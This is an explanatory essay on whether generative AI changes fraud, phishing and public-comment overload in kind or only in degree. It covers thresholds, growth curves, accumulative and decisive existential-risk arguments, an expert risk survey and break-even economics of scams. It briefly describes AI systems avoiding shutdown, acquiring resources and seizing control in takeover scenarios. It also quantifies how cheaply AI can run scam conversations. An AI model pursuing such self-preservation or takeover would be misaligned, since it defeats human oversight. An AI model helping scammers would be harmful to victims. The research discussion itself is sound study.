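# When AI Makes Existing Harms Different in Kind: Thresholds, Evidence and Methods of Detection

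## What counts as a change in kind rather than in amount

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech and video on request. Some people use it for fraud, propaganda and harassment. These are existing harms, meaning harms that people caused before generative AI. Amplification is a rise in the amount, reach, speed or success rate of an existing harm because of AI, and much of the worry about AI's near-term effects is about amplification. If a harm is only amplified, extra police, moderators and public warnings could be an adequate response. But the harm may at some point undergo a qualitative change, which is a change in how it works, who can cause it, whether defences work against it or whether anyone can reverse it. The familiar responses might then stop working, even if a society greatly expands them.

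### The scam message

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a stranger befriends or courts someone by text, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers, many of whom were survivors of trafficking. Workers first contact large numbers of people, often with a "wrong number" text, and drop those who have little money or too many doubts. They message the rest daily for weeks to build trust, then senior staff take over and extract the money. In one Myanmar division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building, largely from scripts.

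AI has made several parts of that labour easier. All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers paste in a rough draft and ask for a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. They also translate messages into Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish and other languages. When they paste in the victim's chat history, they get a suitable reply, which makes a long conversation easier to keep up. They use face-swapping software for the occasional video call meant to prove the persona is real. Some groups were trying out ways for one worker to run several chats at once. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from end to end. The reason was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The syndicates also kept the final extraction of money for their most skilled people.

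Models may be capable of much more than syndicates currently use them for. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text with two partners for a week without knowing that one of the two was an AI system. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI system got 46% to comply, compared with 18% for the human partners, and volunteers also reported more trust in the AI system. Little can be concluded from the size of that gap, since the sample was small, the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps. But the models in the study, which newer ones have since surpassed, could already sustain a week of trust-building.

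INTERPOL (2026) estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. That is a large amplification, but we can't tell from a profit ratio whether the fraud has only become more efficient or has turned into a different problem.

### Capability thresholds and harm thresholds

Writers on AI risk use the word "threshold" for two different things. A capability threshold is a level of ability above which an AI model's developer or a regulator treats the model as dangerous. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this is the most common kind of threshold in the safety frameworks that leading developers publish. A harm threshold is a level of harmful activity above which a society or institution responds differently, for example by ceasing to function. Testers can look for a capability threshold in a laboratory,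 but they cannot find a harm threshold by testing a model, because it depends on how the society or institution responds.

Developers have a practical reason to rely on capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that it would be more principled to set limits on risk itself, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. But they advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability for now, as an imperfect proxy for risk, because estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable.

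*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a chain from capability to harm: someone develops a system, someone uses it in a way that could hurt people, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has further effects. A capability threshold sits at the beginning of the chain and a harm threshold near the end, so a model can pass the first while society remains far from the second. In romance-baiting, for example, a model able to win a stranger's trust changes little while syndicates find coerced workers cheaper. Its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it, may also be small.

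An institution can also reach a harm threshold when no model has crossed a capability threshold. After the 2020 US election, coordinated activists flooded local election offices with public-records requests, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to show how easily such an office overloads even without advanced tools. Harm thresholds also change without any change in the models, since an office can absorb more requests after hiring staff or redesigning its procedures and fewer after losing staff.

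### Five tests for a change in kind

The distinction between kind and degree has been part of this debate since at least *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a forecast of how criminals and states might exploit the technology. It predicted that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and alter the typical character of threats. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also warns that AI can change the risks of misuse in kind as well as in degree. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat harms to individuals, such as fraud, as a separate class of risk once they scale or are coordinated in ways that degrade institutions. None of these sources provides a procedure for sorting cases. The five tests below are working tests drawn from this literature, not an agreed standard, and they can give different results for the same case.

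One sign of a qualitative change is that a scarce input stops limiting the harm. Spear phishing, which means sending messages tailored to one recipient to extract money or secrets, used to need skilled people to pick a target, research the target's contacts and write something plausible in the right language. Attackers had to choose between a few good attempts and many crude ones. In a simple model, a target is worth pursuing when p × v > c, where p is the chance of success, v is the sum the attacker could take and c is the cost of the attempt. Suppose p is 1%. If an attempt costs $500 in labour, only people with more than $50,000 to lose are worth pursuing. If it costs $5, anyone with more than $500 to lose is. Even if the cost falls smoothly, at some point labour no longer limits who is targeted, and something else becomes the limit. In romance-baiting, that would probably be the senior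 staff who handle the final extraction.

Defences that used to work may also fail together. A cautious person who doubts an online friend might look for clumsy language, ask about something said last week, or insist on a video call. If each check catches 90% of impostors and the checks fail independently, one impostor in a thousand passes all three. AI tools now help impostors write fluently, keep track of the conversation and change their faces on video, so an impostor who passes one check is more likely to pass the others, and using several checks adds less protection. The interviews with scam workers show that they use AI tools for these purposes, but cannot show how often victims still detect the deception.

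Other harms reinforce themselves. Public agencies often have a legal duty to accept and process comments from citizens, and the effort of writing one used to keep the number manageable. If AI removes that effort, agencies can be overloaded with comments. Every group that wants attention then has a reason to send more, which adds to the overload. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this to a congestion game, a situation in game theory where each party's sensible choice slows a shared resource for everyone. Strong enough feedback can produce a tipping point, after which the system moves to a new state without further pushing.

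Irreversibility is harder to define. The test used here is whether society could return to its earlier condition if the pressure stopped. A victim's permanent loss of savings isn't enough to meet it, because fraud caused such losses long before computers. An agency that receives more comments than it can handle might obtain a rule that releases it from the duty to respond, and the rule could remain in force after the volume fell. The textbook chapter *Systemic Risks* describes a broader version, in which firms and states adopt AI because their rivals have, and each step makes turning back harder. In a middle case, called hysteresis, a return is possible but takes a larger reduction in pressure than the increase that caused the change.

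The remaining test is whether the harm damages something new. In a public consultation with perfect identity checks, every comment would come from a real citizen. Officials have long treated length, polish and careful argument as rough signs of how much people know and care. Once most citizens draft with AI, those signs mean little, and officials can misjudge public opinion even though no comment is fraudulent. The damage is to the institution's understanding of what people think. Citizens may similarly misjudge what their neighbours believe.

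Romance-baiting meets only some of the tests for a change in kind. Translation has made skill in the victim's language less scarce as an input, and several personal checks look weaker. But the interviews show no sign of a self-feeding loop or an irreversible change, and the target is still a person's trust and savings. AI-written public comments fit the tests of scarce input, self-feeding growth and a new target better. They may fit the irreversibility test less well, because an agency could replace open comment with panels of randomly selected citizens, one of the remedies that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues discuss.

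The scarce-input test is probably the easiest to meet and the weakest on its own. Email eliminated the cost of postage for fraudulent letters, and people coped, partly thanks to spam filters. The irreversibility test is much harder to meet. Because meeting some tests is more alarming than meeting others, anyone who says that a harm has changed in kind should say in which respect.

### Why a steep curve is not a threshold

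None of the five tests involves speed, so a very steep rise in harm can still be only amplification. A change in kind can also be gradual. *Systemic Risks*, for example, points out that no clear line separates helpful AI influence from dangerous dependence.

The most common kind of steep rise is exponential growth, in which a quantity grows in proportion to its current size. If there are N scams now and the number doubles every T months, there will be N × 2^(t/T) after t months. The number doubles in the T months after any date on the curve, so no date is special in this respect. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives everyday examples in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*: a bank account at 1% interest doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23. Such growth is common in nature and society, and he doesn't think it makes a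 quantity special.

The bend, or "knee", that people see in an exponential curve is an illusion, as Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Stretching or shrinking the vertical axis moves the bend to another date, and plotting the same numbers on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, turns the curve into a straight line. The writer Kevin Kelly makes the same observation in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. On ordinary axes an exponential appears to take off at the end of the chart, so someone drawing it in 1800 would have concluded that the take-off was happening then.

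A threshold has to come from something other than the growth itself, usually a limit in whatever the growing quantity runs into. Suppose an office can read 1,000 submissions a month and receives 125, then 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. A backlog starts when submissions pass 1,000, because that is the office's capacity. Steady growth of 50 a month would cause the same backlog later. If the office doubled its staff, submissions that kept doubling would reach the new limit just one doubling later.

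Exponential growth also doesn't last. Modis argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. A fraud that needs victims with savings must have a ceiling too. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. Modis calculates that the exponential doesn't run 15% above the S-curve until growth reaches 13% of the ceiling. An S-curve does have a distinctive point, its middle, but that is where growth begins to slow.

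When the data show a sudden jump, the first thing to check is whether the choice of measure produced it. Research on "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger, provides a clear example. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) shows how a smooth improvement can look like a leap. If a model must produce five tokens (small chunks of text) and scores a point only when all five are right, and it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then its chance of scoring is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. If the test instead counts wrong tokens, the result improves steadily. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both of which give full credit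 or none.

A cut-off can make a gradual change look sudden. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score rises steadily, but the report shows only whether it exceeds a fixed mark. The report therefore switches from 0 to 1 even though the score never jumps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that whether growth in machine intelligence counts as "faster than exponential" can also depend on the measure used.

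Some jumps in ability remain under a better measure. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tracked models during training and found that performance on two exams rose sharply once the models' prediction error fell below a certain level. The jump remained when they replaced right-or-wrong marking with continuous scores. However, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, which found the classic sharp transition on none of them. Sudden jumps in ability look rarer than the first reports suggested, though Du's result is a good reason not to rule them out.

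Despite the argument about benchmarks, an all-or-nothing measure is sometimes the right one for harms. A scam pays only if the victim answers, stays, trusts, invests and fails to get the money back, so a modest improvement at each of these five steps can multiply the number of completed scams. The steep rise in losses would be real, even without a jump in any model's ability. The rise would still be amplification, unless it also exhausted a defence, set off a loop or met one of the other tests.

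## Arguments and expert ratings on whether everyday AI harms add up to catastrophe

A single harm such as romance-baiting can grow very large without endangering a whole society. Some writers argue that many such harms together could do so, which they call accumulative risk. Others expect the most serious danger to come from new AI capabilities, and still others expect institutions to cope, as they did with earlier technologies.

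The disagreement is partly about what "main danger" means. Fraud hurts people every day and no AI system has taken over a country, so anyone who judges danger by present victims will put existing harms first. But most of the argument is about the worst that could happen.

### The accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive route, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, an AI system more capable than humans. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Most of the disruptions she lists are familiar, such as manipulation, disinformation, surveillance and job losses.

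Her account has four steps taken from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. The first is a perturbation, which can be as small as one mistaken trade on a stock exchange. Second, links between systems spread the disturbance, as when automated traders react to the mistake and to each other's reactions. Third, the effects compound, either because one system builds on another's faulty output or because the disturbance returns to its source and grows with each pass. Fourth, the whole system changes abruptly at a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh sees feedback loops in politics too, as when a government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

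On the decisive route, the damage comes from a single superintelligence that can reach every important system. Nothing checks it, because each resource it gains makes it better at gaining more. On the accumulative route, many separate AI systems do the damage, and each affects only some institutions. Societies may partly recover between disruptions, but they become less able to correct themselves as damage from different sources builds up.

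Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into home networks through fridges and mirrors, and private labs with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Having learned to distrust what they see and hear, people riot and hinder repairs. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

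The story shows how the steps could fit together, but it is weak evidence that everyday harms could do this much damage. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, and AI-designed pathogens are a new danger rather than an old one made easier to produce. The scenario follows only a distrustful society. Isolating the effect of accumulated harm would require imagining the same blackout in a trusting society and asking whether it would recover.

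Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to think that shocks now spread fast, but a much weaker reason to think that recovery would be impossible, since societies did come through Covid.

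She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring of critical thresholds and early warning signs. But monitors would need to know which levels to watch for, and Kasirzadeh leaves the threshold values to later work. She names four inputs for setting them: assessments of likelihood and impact, precedents from how earlier risks developed, expert consensus, and continual monitoring to keep the values up to date. Until someone sets the values, the hypothesis is hard to test, because a decade without a catastrophe is consistent with both a resilient society and one close to failure.

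### Harms that make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, puts more weight on how harms interact. A polycrisis is a set of crises that aggravate one another. In Bales's model, AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, which together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

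The second claim is the crux, and Bales's main argument for it is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with any problem. If AI raises unemployment and inequality, people shut out of the elite may try to overthrow it, and the conflict weakens the state. Frequent cyberattacks or accidents use up money and staff needed for other problems. Covid, for example, left UK health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which may leave the people with the most power to act with the least reason to do so. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

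These mechanisms are more specific than a general appeal to networks, and researchers could check some of them, for instance by looking at whether a health service that had just dealt with a cyberattack responded more slowly to the next emergency.

Harms may also reinforce each other in a loop. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation disrupts society, the disruption raises unemployment, and the unemployed become alienated and more susceptible to disinformation. The danger depends on how much of the effect carries over from each pass to the next. Suppose the loop starts with damage d and each pass adds k times the damage added by the pass before. The total is then d + kd + k²d + …, which equals d/(1 − k) if k is below 1. At k = 0.5 the total is twice the original damage, and at k = 0.9 it is ten times. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Bales likewise considers loops most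 worrying when the intensification fades slowly or not at all, but doesn't estimate how fast it would fade.

Interactions can also reduce harm. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and AI could make governments more capable. Bales mentions both possibilities but sets them aside because the aim is to explore how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. The argument therefore supports taking a polycrisis seriously, but it cannot establish whether one is likely or a bigger danger than others.

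Bales starts from a fairly ordinary future in which no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Bales describes three paths from there to catastrophe: power could become extremely concentrated, AI systems could end up making most of the decisions that shape society, or AI systems could seize control. Bales finds a takeover more plausible in a society already in polycrisis, since AI systems might already hold a good deal of power and people would be less able to organise against them. If that is right, everyday harms and advanced capabilities can contribute to the danger together, because a less capable AI system could overpower a weaker society.

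### Losing influence without a crisis

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a decline that needs no attack or triggering event. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can put pressure on them by striking, shopping elsewhere or voting. As AI takes over the work, this pressure weakens, even if each decision to adopt AI was sensible by itself. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to look after its citizens. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in another, because people with little economic power have trouble defending their political power.

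This would be a change in kind by the irreversibility test, since people would no longer be able to reverse it. But it has little to do with amplifying existing harms, because the cause is useful AI that people adopt willingly, and criminals and propagandists play almost no part. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think fraud and propaganda are minor problems by comparison.

The argument also requires AI to replace people very widely, because a government that still needs most of its citizens to work and pay taxes has to bargain with them. And voters and legislators would have to let the change continue while they could still stop it. This is plausible because any country or company that held back might lose out to its rivals, but it is a prediction about politics as much as about AI.

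### New capabilities and adapting institutions

Kasirzadeh associates the decisive view with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. The case for it often rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI system could combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. If this is the main danger, better fraud prevention will do little to reduce it.

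The decisive view requires an AI system that is both able to defeat human resistance and inclined to try. Bales notes that one can doubt either condition, and that people might avoid building such a system or use other AI tools to resist it. Those doubts don't apply to a less exotic scenario, in which AI helps a small group of people make a biological weapon. The AI wouldn't need goals of its own, and harms wouldn't need to accumulate, because one release of a pathogen could kill many people even in a society whose institutions had been working well.

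The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies still have to turn them into products, and organisations have to change how they work before those products make much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these delays to give institutions time to adapt. They also think that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, so much of the protection has to come from email filters, browsers and similar safeguards.

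"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, loss of trust, a polluted information environment and creeping authoritarianism matter more than takeover scenarios. It disagrees with Kasirzadeh about where such harms lead, regarding them as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. It also observes that her account relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, which is a fair description of the 2040 scenario.

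Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption is most convincing for places such as hospitals, where a new tool has to meet safety rules and fit established routines. Criminals face fewer such obstacles, as the romance-baiting workers' daily use of ChatGPT suggests. Organisations that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to adopt defences against it. Even so, the syndicates preferred cheap coerced labour to full automation, which is the sort of gap between what AI can do and how it is used that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Models have become much more capable since their essay appeared, but this alone doesn't refute it, because its main prediction is about adoption.

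### When harms outpace recovery

All sides accept that AI causes some damage and that societies repair some of it. Simple arithmetic makes their disagreement more precise. Let D be the existing damage to a society's institutions, h the new damage each year and r the share of existing damage that the society repairs each year. A year later, the damage is (1 − r)D + h. If h and r stay the same, the damage settles at h/r, where repairs match new damage. With 10 units of new damage a year and half the existing damage repaired, the total settles at 20. If new damage doubles, the total settles at 40. If new damage stays at 10 units a year but the repair share falls to a tenth, the total settles at 100.

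So a steady stream of harm doesn't accumulate without limit. Damage keeps rising only if the harm keeps growing or the society keeps getting worse at repair. A large enough shock could also cause collapse while damage is stable, and mathematical models of tipping describe how a small further push can do the same.

The damage must also last. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does great harm. Emissions add up because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. Damage from AI-enabled fraud less clearly lasts in the same way. Victims may never get their savings back, but a bank can replace an identity check that has stopped working. Public trust might take much longer to restore, so the accumulative hypothesis seems more plausible for harms to trust than for financial losses.

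For different harms to combine, they must also draw on the same capacity. In large volumes, scams burden banks and police, and AI-written comments burden public agencies. If each institution can handle its own problem, the harms stay separate. They combine when they compete for the same money or the same officials' time, or when damage to one institution removes something that another relies on. Bales's examples are most helpful here, because an exhausted government or a public that can't agree on facts would be worse at dealing with nearly every problem.

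Finally, societies must fail to learn quickly enough. Harm often prompts a response, and r can rise as well as fall. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect expect it to rise. Bales describes disaster fatigue, in which repeated disasters leave people defeatist and institutions dysfunctional, so r falls. Both happen, and neither argument shows which will be more common with AI.

Few measurements are available to help settle the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. It also finds that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments. Real-world use of AI for manipulation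 is documented but not yet widespread, and it may increase as models improve. These findings are equally consistent with the early stage of an accumulation and with a manageable problem, because they include neither the rate of new damage nor the rate of repair.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

Expert judgement is one of Kasirzadeh's four inputs, and a large survey now provides some. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

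Experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Severe harm includes financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm includes more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or a global breakdown of truth and trust. The blackout that sets off the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario would already count as catastrophic on this scale.

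The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity, business as usual (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
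|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The experts expected considerable harm from both false information and dangerous capabilities. They gave the two almost the same mean severity but thought false information much less likely to cause a catastrophe. The difference in likelihood is uncertain because the intervals overlap slightly and the two groups of raters were not identical. It is also smaller under pragmatic mitigations, which lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by nearly 10 percentage points.

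The table's categories don't separate old harms from new capabilities. "False information" covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently. Deliberate propaganda belongs to a category for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and another category combines fraud and scams with targeted manipulation. A model's own ability to persuade and manipulate counts as a dangerous capability, alongside weapons development and cyber-offence. The 21.5% therefore covers more than manipulation, and there is no way to tell how much of it manipulation accounts for. Fraud is not among the five risks with the highest mean severity, but the experts gave it, like every other risk on the list, a more than 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

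Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone on the panel, whatever their expertise, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%. About as many experts chose disinformation and influence (22.1%) as dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Another 21.6% chose the loss of a shared reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without common facts. The panel also rated finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, and an MIT Sloan article about the study lists amplified fraud among the reasons.

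The percentages are averages of opinion, not observed frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and the raters assessed their own specialities, which they may consider especially important. Earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, although the tournaments defined a catastrophe as killing 800 million people rather than one million. The ranking of the risks is probably more informative than the figures, since a general tendency to worry would raise all of them.

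The severity scale also mixes amount and kind. In a pilot, the team set the minimum financial loss for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Fraud could pass the new threshold through amplification alone, but the same level also includes a global breakdown of truth and trust, which would be a qualitative change. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. A single percentage can therefore combine answers from experts who imagined enormous losses with answers from experts who imagined a different kind of society.

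The experts may also have counted harm differently. They rated how likely each level of harm was "to occur" over five years, which leaves unclear whether to add up many small losses. One panellist, writing about AI systems that perform worse for some groups of people, added up losses across the global economy. The same panellist asked whether to count all the harm or only the marginal risk, meaning the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. Different answers to that question could lead to very different ratings.

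The experts rated each risk separately, which is the study's biggest gap as a test of the accumulative hypothesis. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some risks interact, and warn that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe across all the risks. The catastrophes are probably correlated, so nobody can calculate that chance from the individual figures alone. To test Kasirzadeh's or Bales's argument, a panel would have to estimate conditional probabilities, such as a country's chance of recovering from a month-long blackout with fraud and disinformation at today's levels, and at ten times those levels.

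## Models of how a steady increase can cause a sudden change

Ten times as much fraud might do ten times the damage, or far more, depending on how the damage comes about. Three simple mechanisms can turn a steady change into an abrupt one. An attack can become cheap enough to be profitable, an institution can run out of capacity, or a harm can start to cause more of itself. Mathematical models of all three predate generative AI. They help identify the conditions a threshold requires, but cannot establish that any real harm has one.

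### Cheaper attacks and the break-even point

As in the phishing example, an attack is profitable when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost (p × v > c). Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If each attempt costs $5, the attacker needs to gain more than $5,000 from each success. If each attempt costs 5 cents, the attacker needs to gain only a little more than $50.

This is a real threshold for any one person, who is worth attacking at one cost but not at a slightly higher one. For a whole society, how abrupt the change is depends on how savings are distributed. If millions of people have about the same amount to lose, a small fall in cost makes them all worth attacking at once, but if the amounts vary widely, the number of targets grows smoothly as the cost falls.

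Attackers also don't know in advance who will pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a problem of false positives, meaning people who take up a scammer's time and never send money. Suppose a share d of the population would pay if pursued. Each of them brings a net gain G, and each failure costs C. If the scammer pursues a share t of those who would pay and a share f of everyone else, the expected profit per head of population is

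d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C.

Pursuing everyone makes t and f equal to 1 and is profitable only if d > C/(G + C). If 1% of people would pay, the gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

This is Herley's answer to the question in his title. Sending the first email takes almost no work, but someone has to carry on a long exchange with everyone who replies. A believable email would attract many people who later back out. An absurd story about a West African fortune puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on people who are likely to pay. The romance-baiting workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed screen people for the same reason, but by asking questions.

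Scammers have little reason to screen targets when follow-up conversations cost almost nothing. The table applies Herley's model to an invented population of a million, in which 1,000 people would pay and each brings a net gain of $1,000. Given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, the scammer ranks the first as the more likely to pay 90% of the time. Each row gives the most profitable strategy.

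| Cost of a failed conversation | People pursued | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | about 5,500 | 228 |
| $1 | about 183,000 | 818 |
| $0.05 | about 773,000 | 995 |

The number of victims rises about fourfold, while the number of people pursued rises about 140-fold. Both rise continuously, but the scam goes from targeting a few gullible people to targeting most of the population. Banks and police would have far more reports to deal with.

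When failed attempts cost scammers less, people also get less protection from being vulnerable to different scams. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer finds about 17 times fewer victims if potential victims fall into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different scam, because each scam has so few good prospects. If failures cost 400 times less, the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table, the same scammer would pursue about nine in ten of the people who would pay.

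The low cost of failed attempts may matter just as much for who can afford to run a scam. Herley considers an attack that succeeds, on average, once in a thousand attempts. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no victim. At $20 an attempt, those failures would cost $20,000, which a large syndicate could survive but a beginner probably couldn't. At 2.5 cents an attempt, they would cost $25.

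Conversations are already about that cheap. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play both the buyers and a seller who offers free garden furniture but asks for a delivery fee of $70, or $35 up front. All 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents each, and 737 ended in payment. Real people would surely pay much less often than these simulated buyers, whose instructions made them want the furniture. But at 1.5 cents a conversation, a $35 payment would cover the cost even if only one person in 2,300 paid.

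A low price per message can also replace one threshold with another, because profit then depends less on the value of each target and more on the number of targets. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared emails written by human experts with emails from an automated tool. In its middle estimate, either kind brings in about $1.70 on average. The expert's half hour costs about $2.75 at a typical Russian wage, so the attacker loses money on average. An automated email costs about 14 cents, but developing the tool costs an estimated $16,120, which an attacker would recover only after targeting about 10,000 people.

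That estimate depends heavily on how often a click leads to a payment. Heiding and colleagues took this rate from legitimate marketing, and varying it moved the break-even point from 2,859 targets to 54,123. They also left the work of turning a click into money out of the estimate. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the price of the text at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per personalised email, so that price now hardly matters.

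Squire tested only the conversation, but a real scammer also has to cover the cost of a listing, an account that the marketplace doesn't close and a way to move the money. According to Gressel and colleagues, scam workers often set up fake profiles with identity documents that cost $70 to $100. If a $100 profile lasts for 1,000 conversations, it adds 10 cents to the cost of each. If the platform closes it after ten, it adds $10, and the smallest gain worth pursuing at a 0.1% success rate goes back up to about $10,000. Defenders can therefore raise the break-even threshold again by increasing a cost that AI doesn't reduce.

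Another possible defence is to flood scammers with fake victims. Herley suggested this in 2012 because scammers do badly when real victims are rare. In one of his examples, making victims ten times rarer cuts the number a scammer finds by a factor of 1,000. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) model a version in which AI agents pose as victims to learn which bank accounts the criminals use. The scammer looks for suspicious signs and keeps revising an estimate of how likely the other party is to be real. In their simulations, the average scam starts to lose money once AI agents make up 55% to 60% of the scammer's contacts. They say this figure depends on their assumptions and is not a forecast.

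One of those assumptions is that every turn with a fake victim costs the scammer a twentieth of a successful payment. That is reasonable for human labour but much too high for the conversations in Squire's test. Suppose 1% of genuine contacts would pay $35 and each conversation costs the scammer 1.5 cents. To make the scam unprofitable by wasting the scammer's time, defenders would need about 22 fake victims for every genuine contact. They might manage that, since *Game of Phones* (2026) estimates that an automated system can keep a phone scammer talking for 10 to 30 cents a call. But exposing the scammer's bank accounts looks more promising, because cheaper models don't make accounts easier to replace. In Satyam and colleagues' longer simulations, the scammer starts with 50 accounts and loses an account each time an agent learns its details.

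Total losses are a poor test of the break-even model, because they also rise when criminals take more money from the same kinds of people. If cost was limiting scams, cheaper conversations should lead to more attempts on people with little money, more demands for small sums and more believable opening messages. Testing this would require records of both failed and successful attempts, and the prices criminals pay for accounts.

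### Queues near capacity

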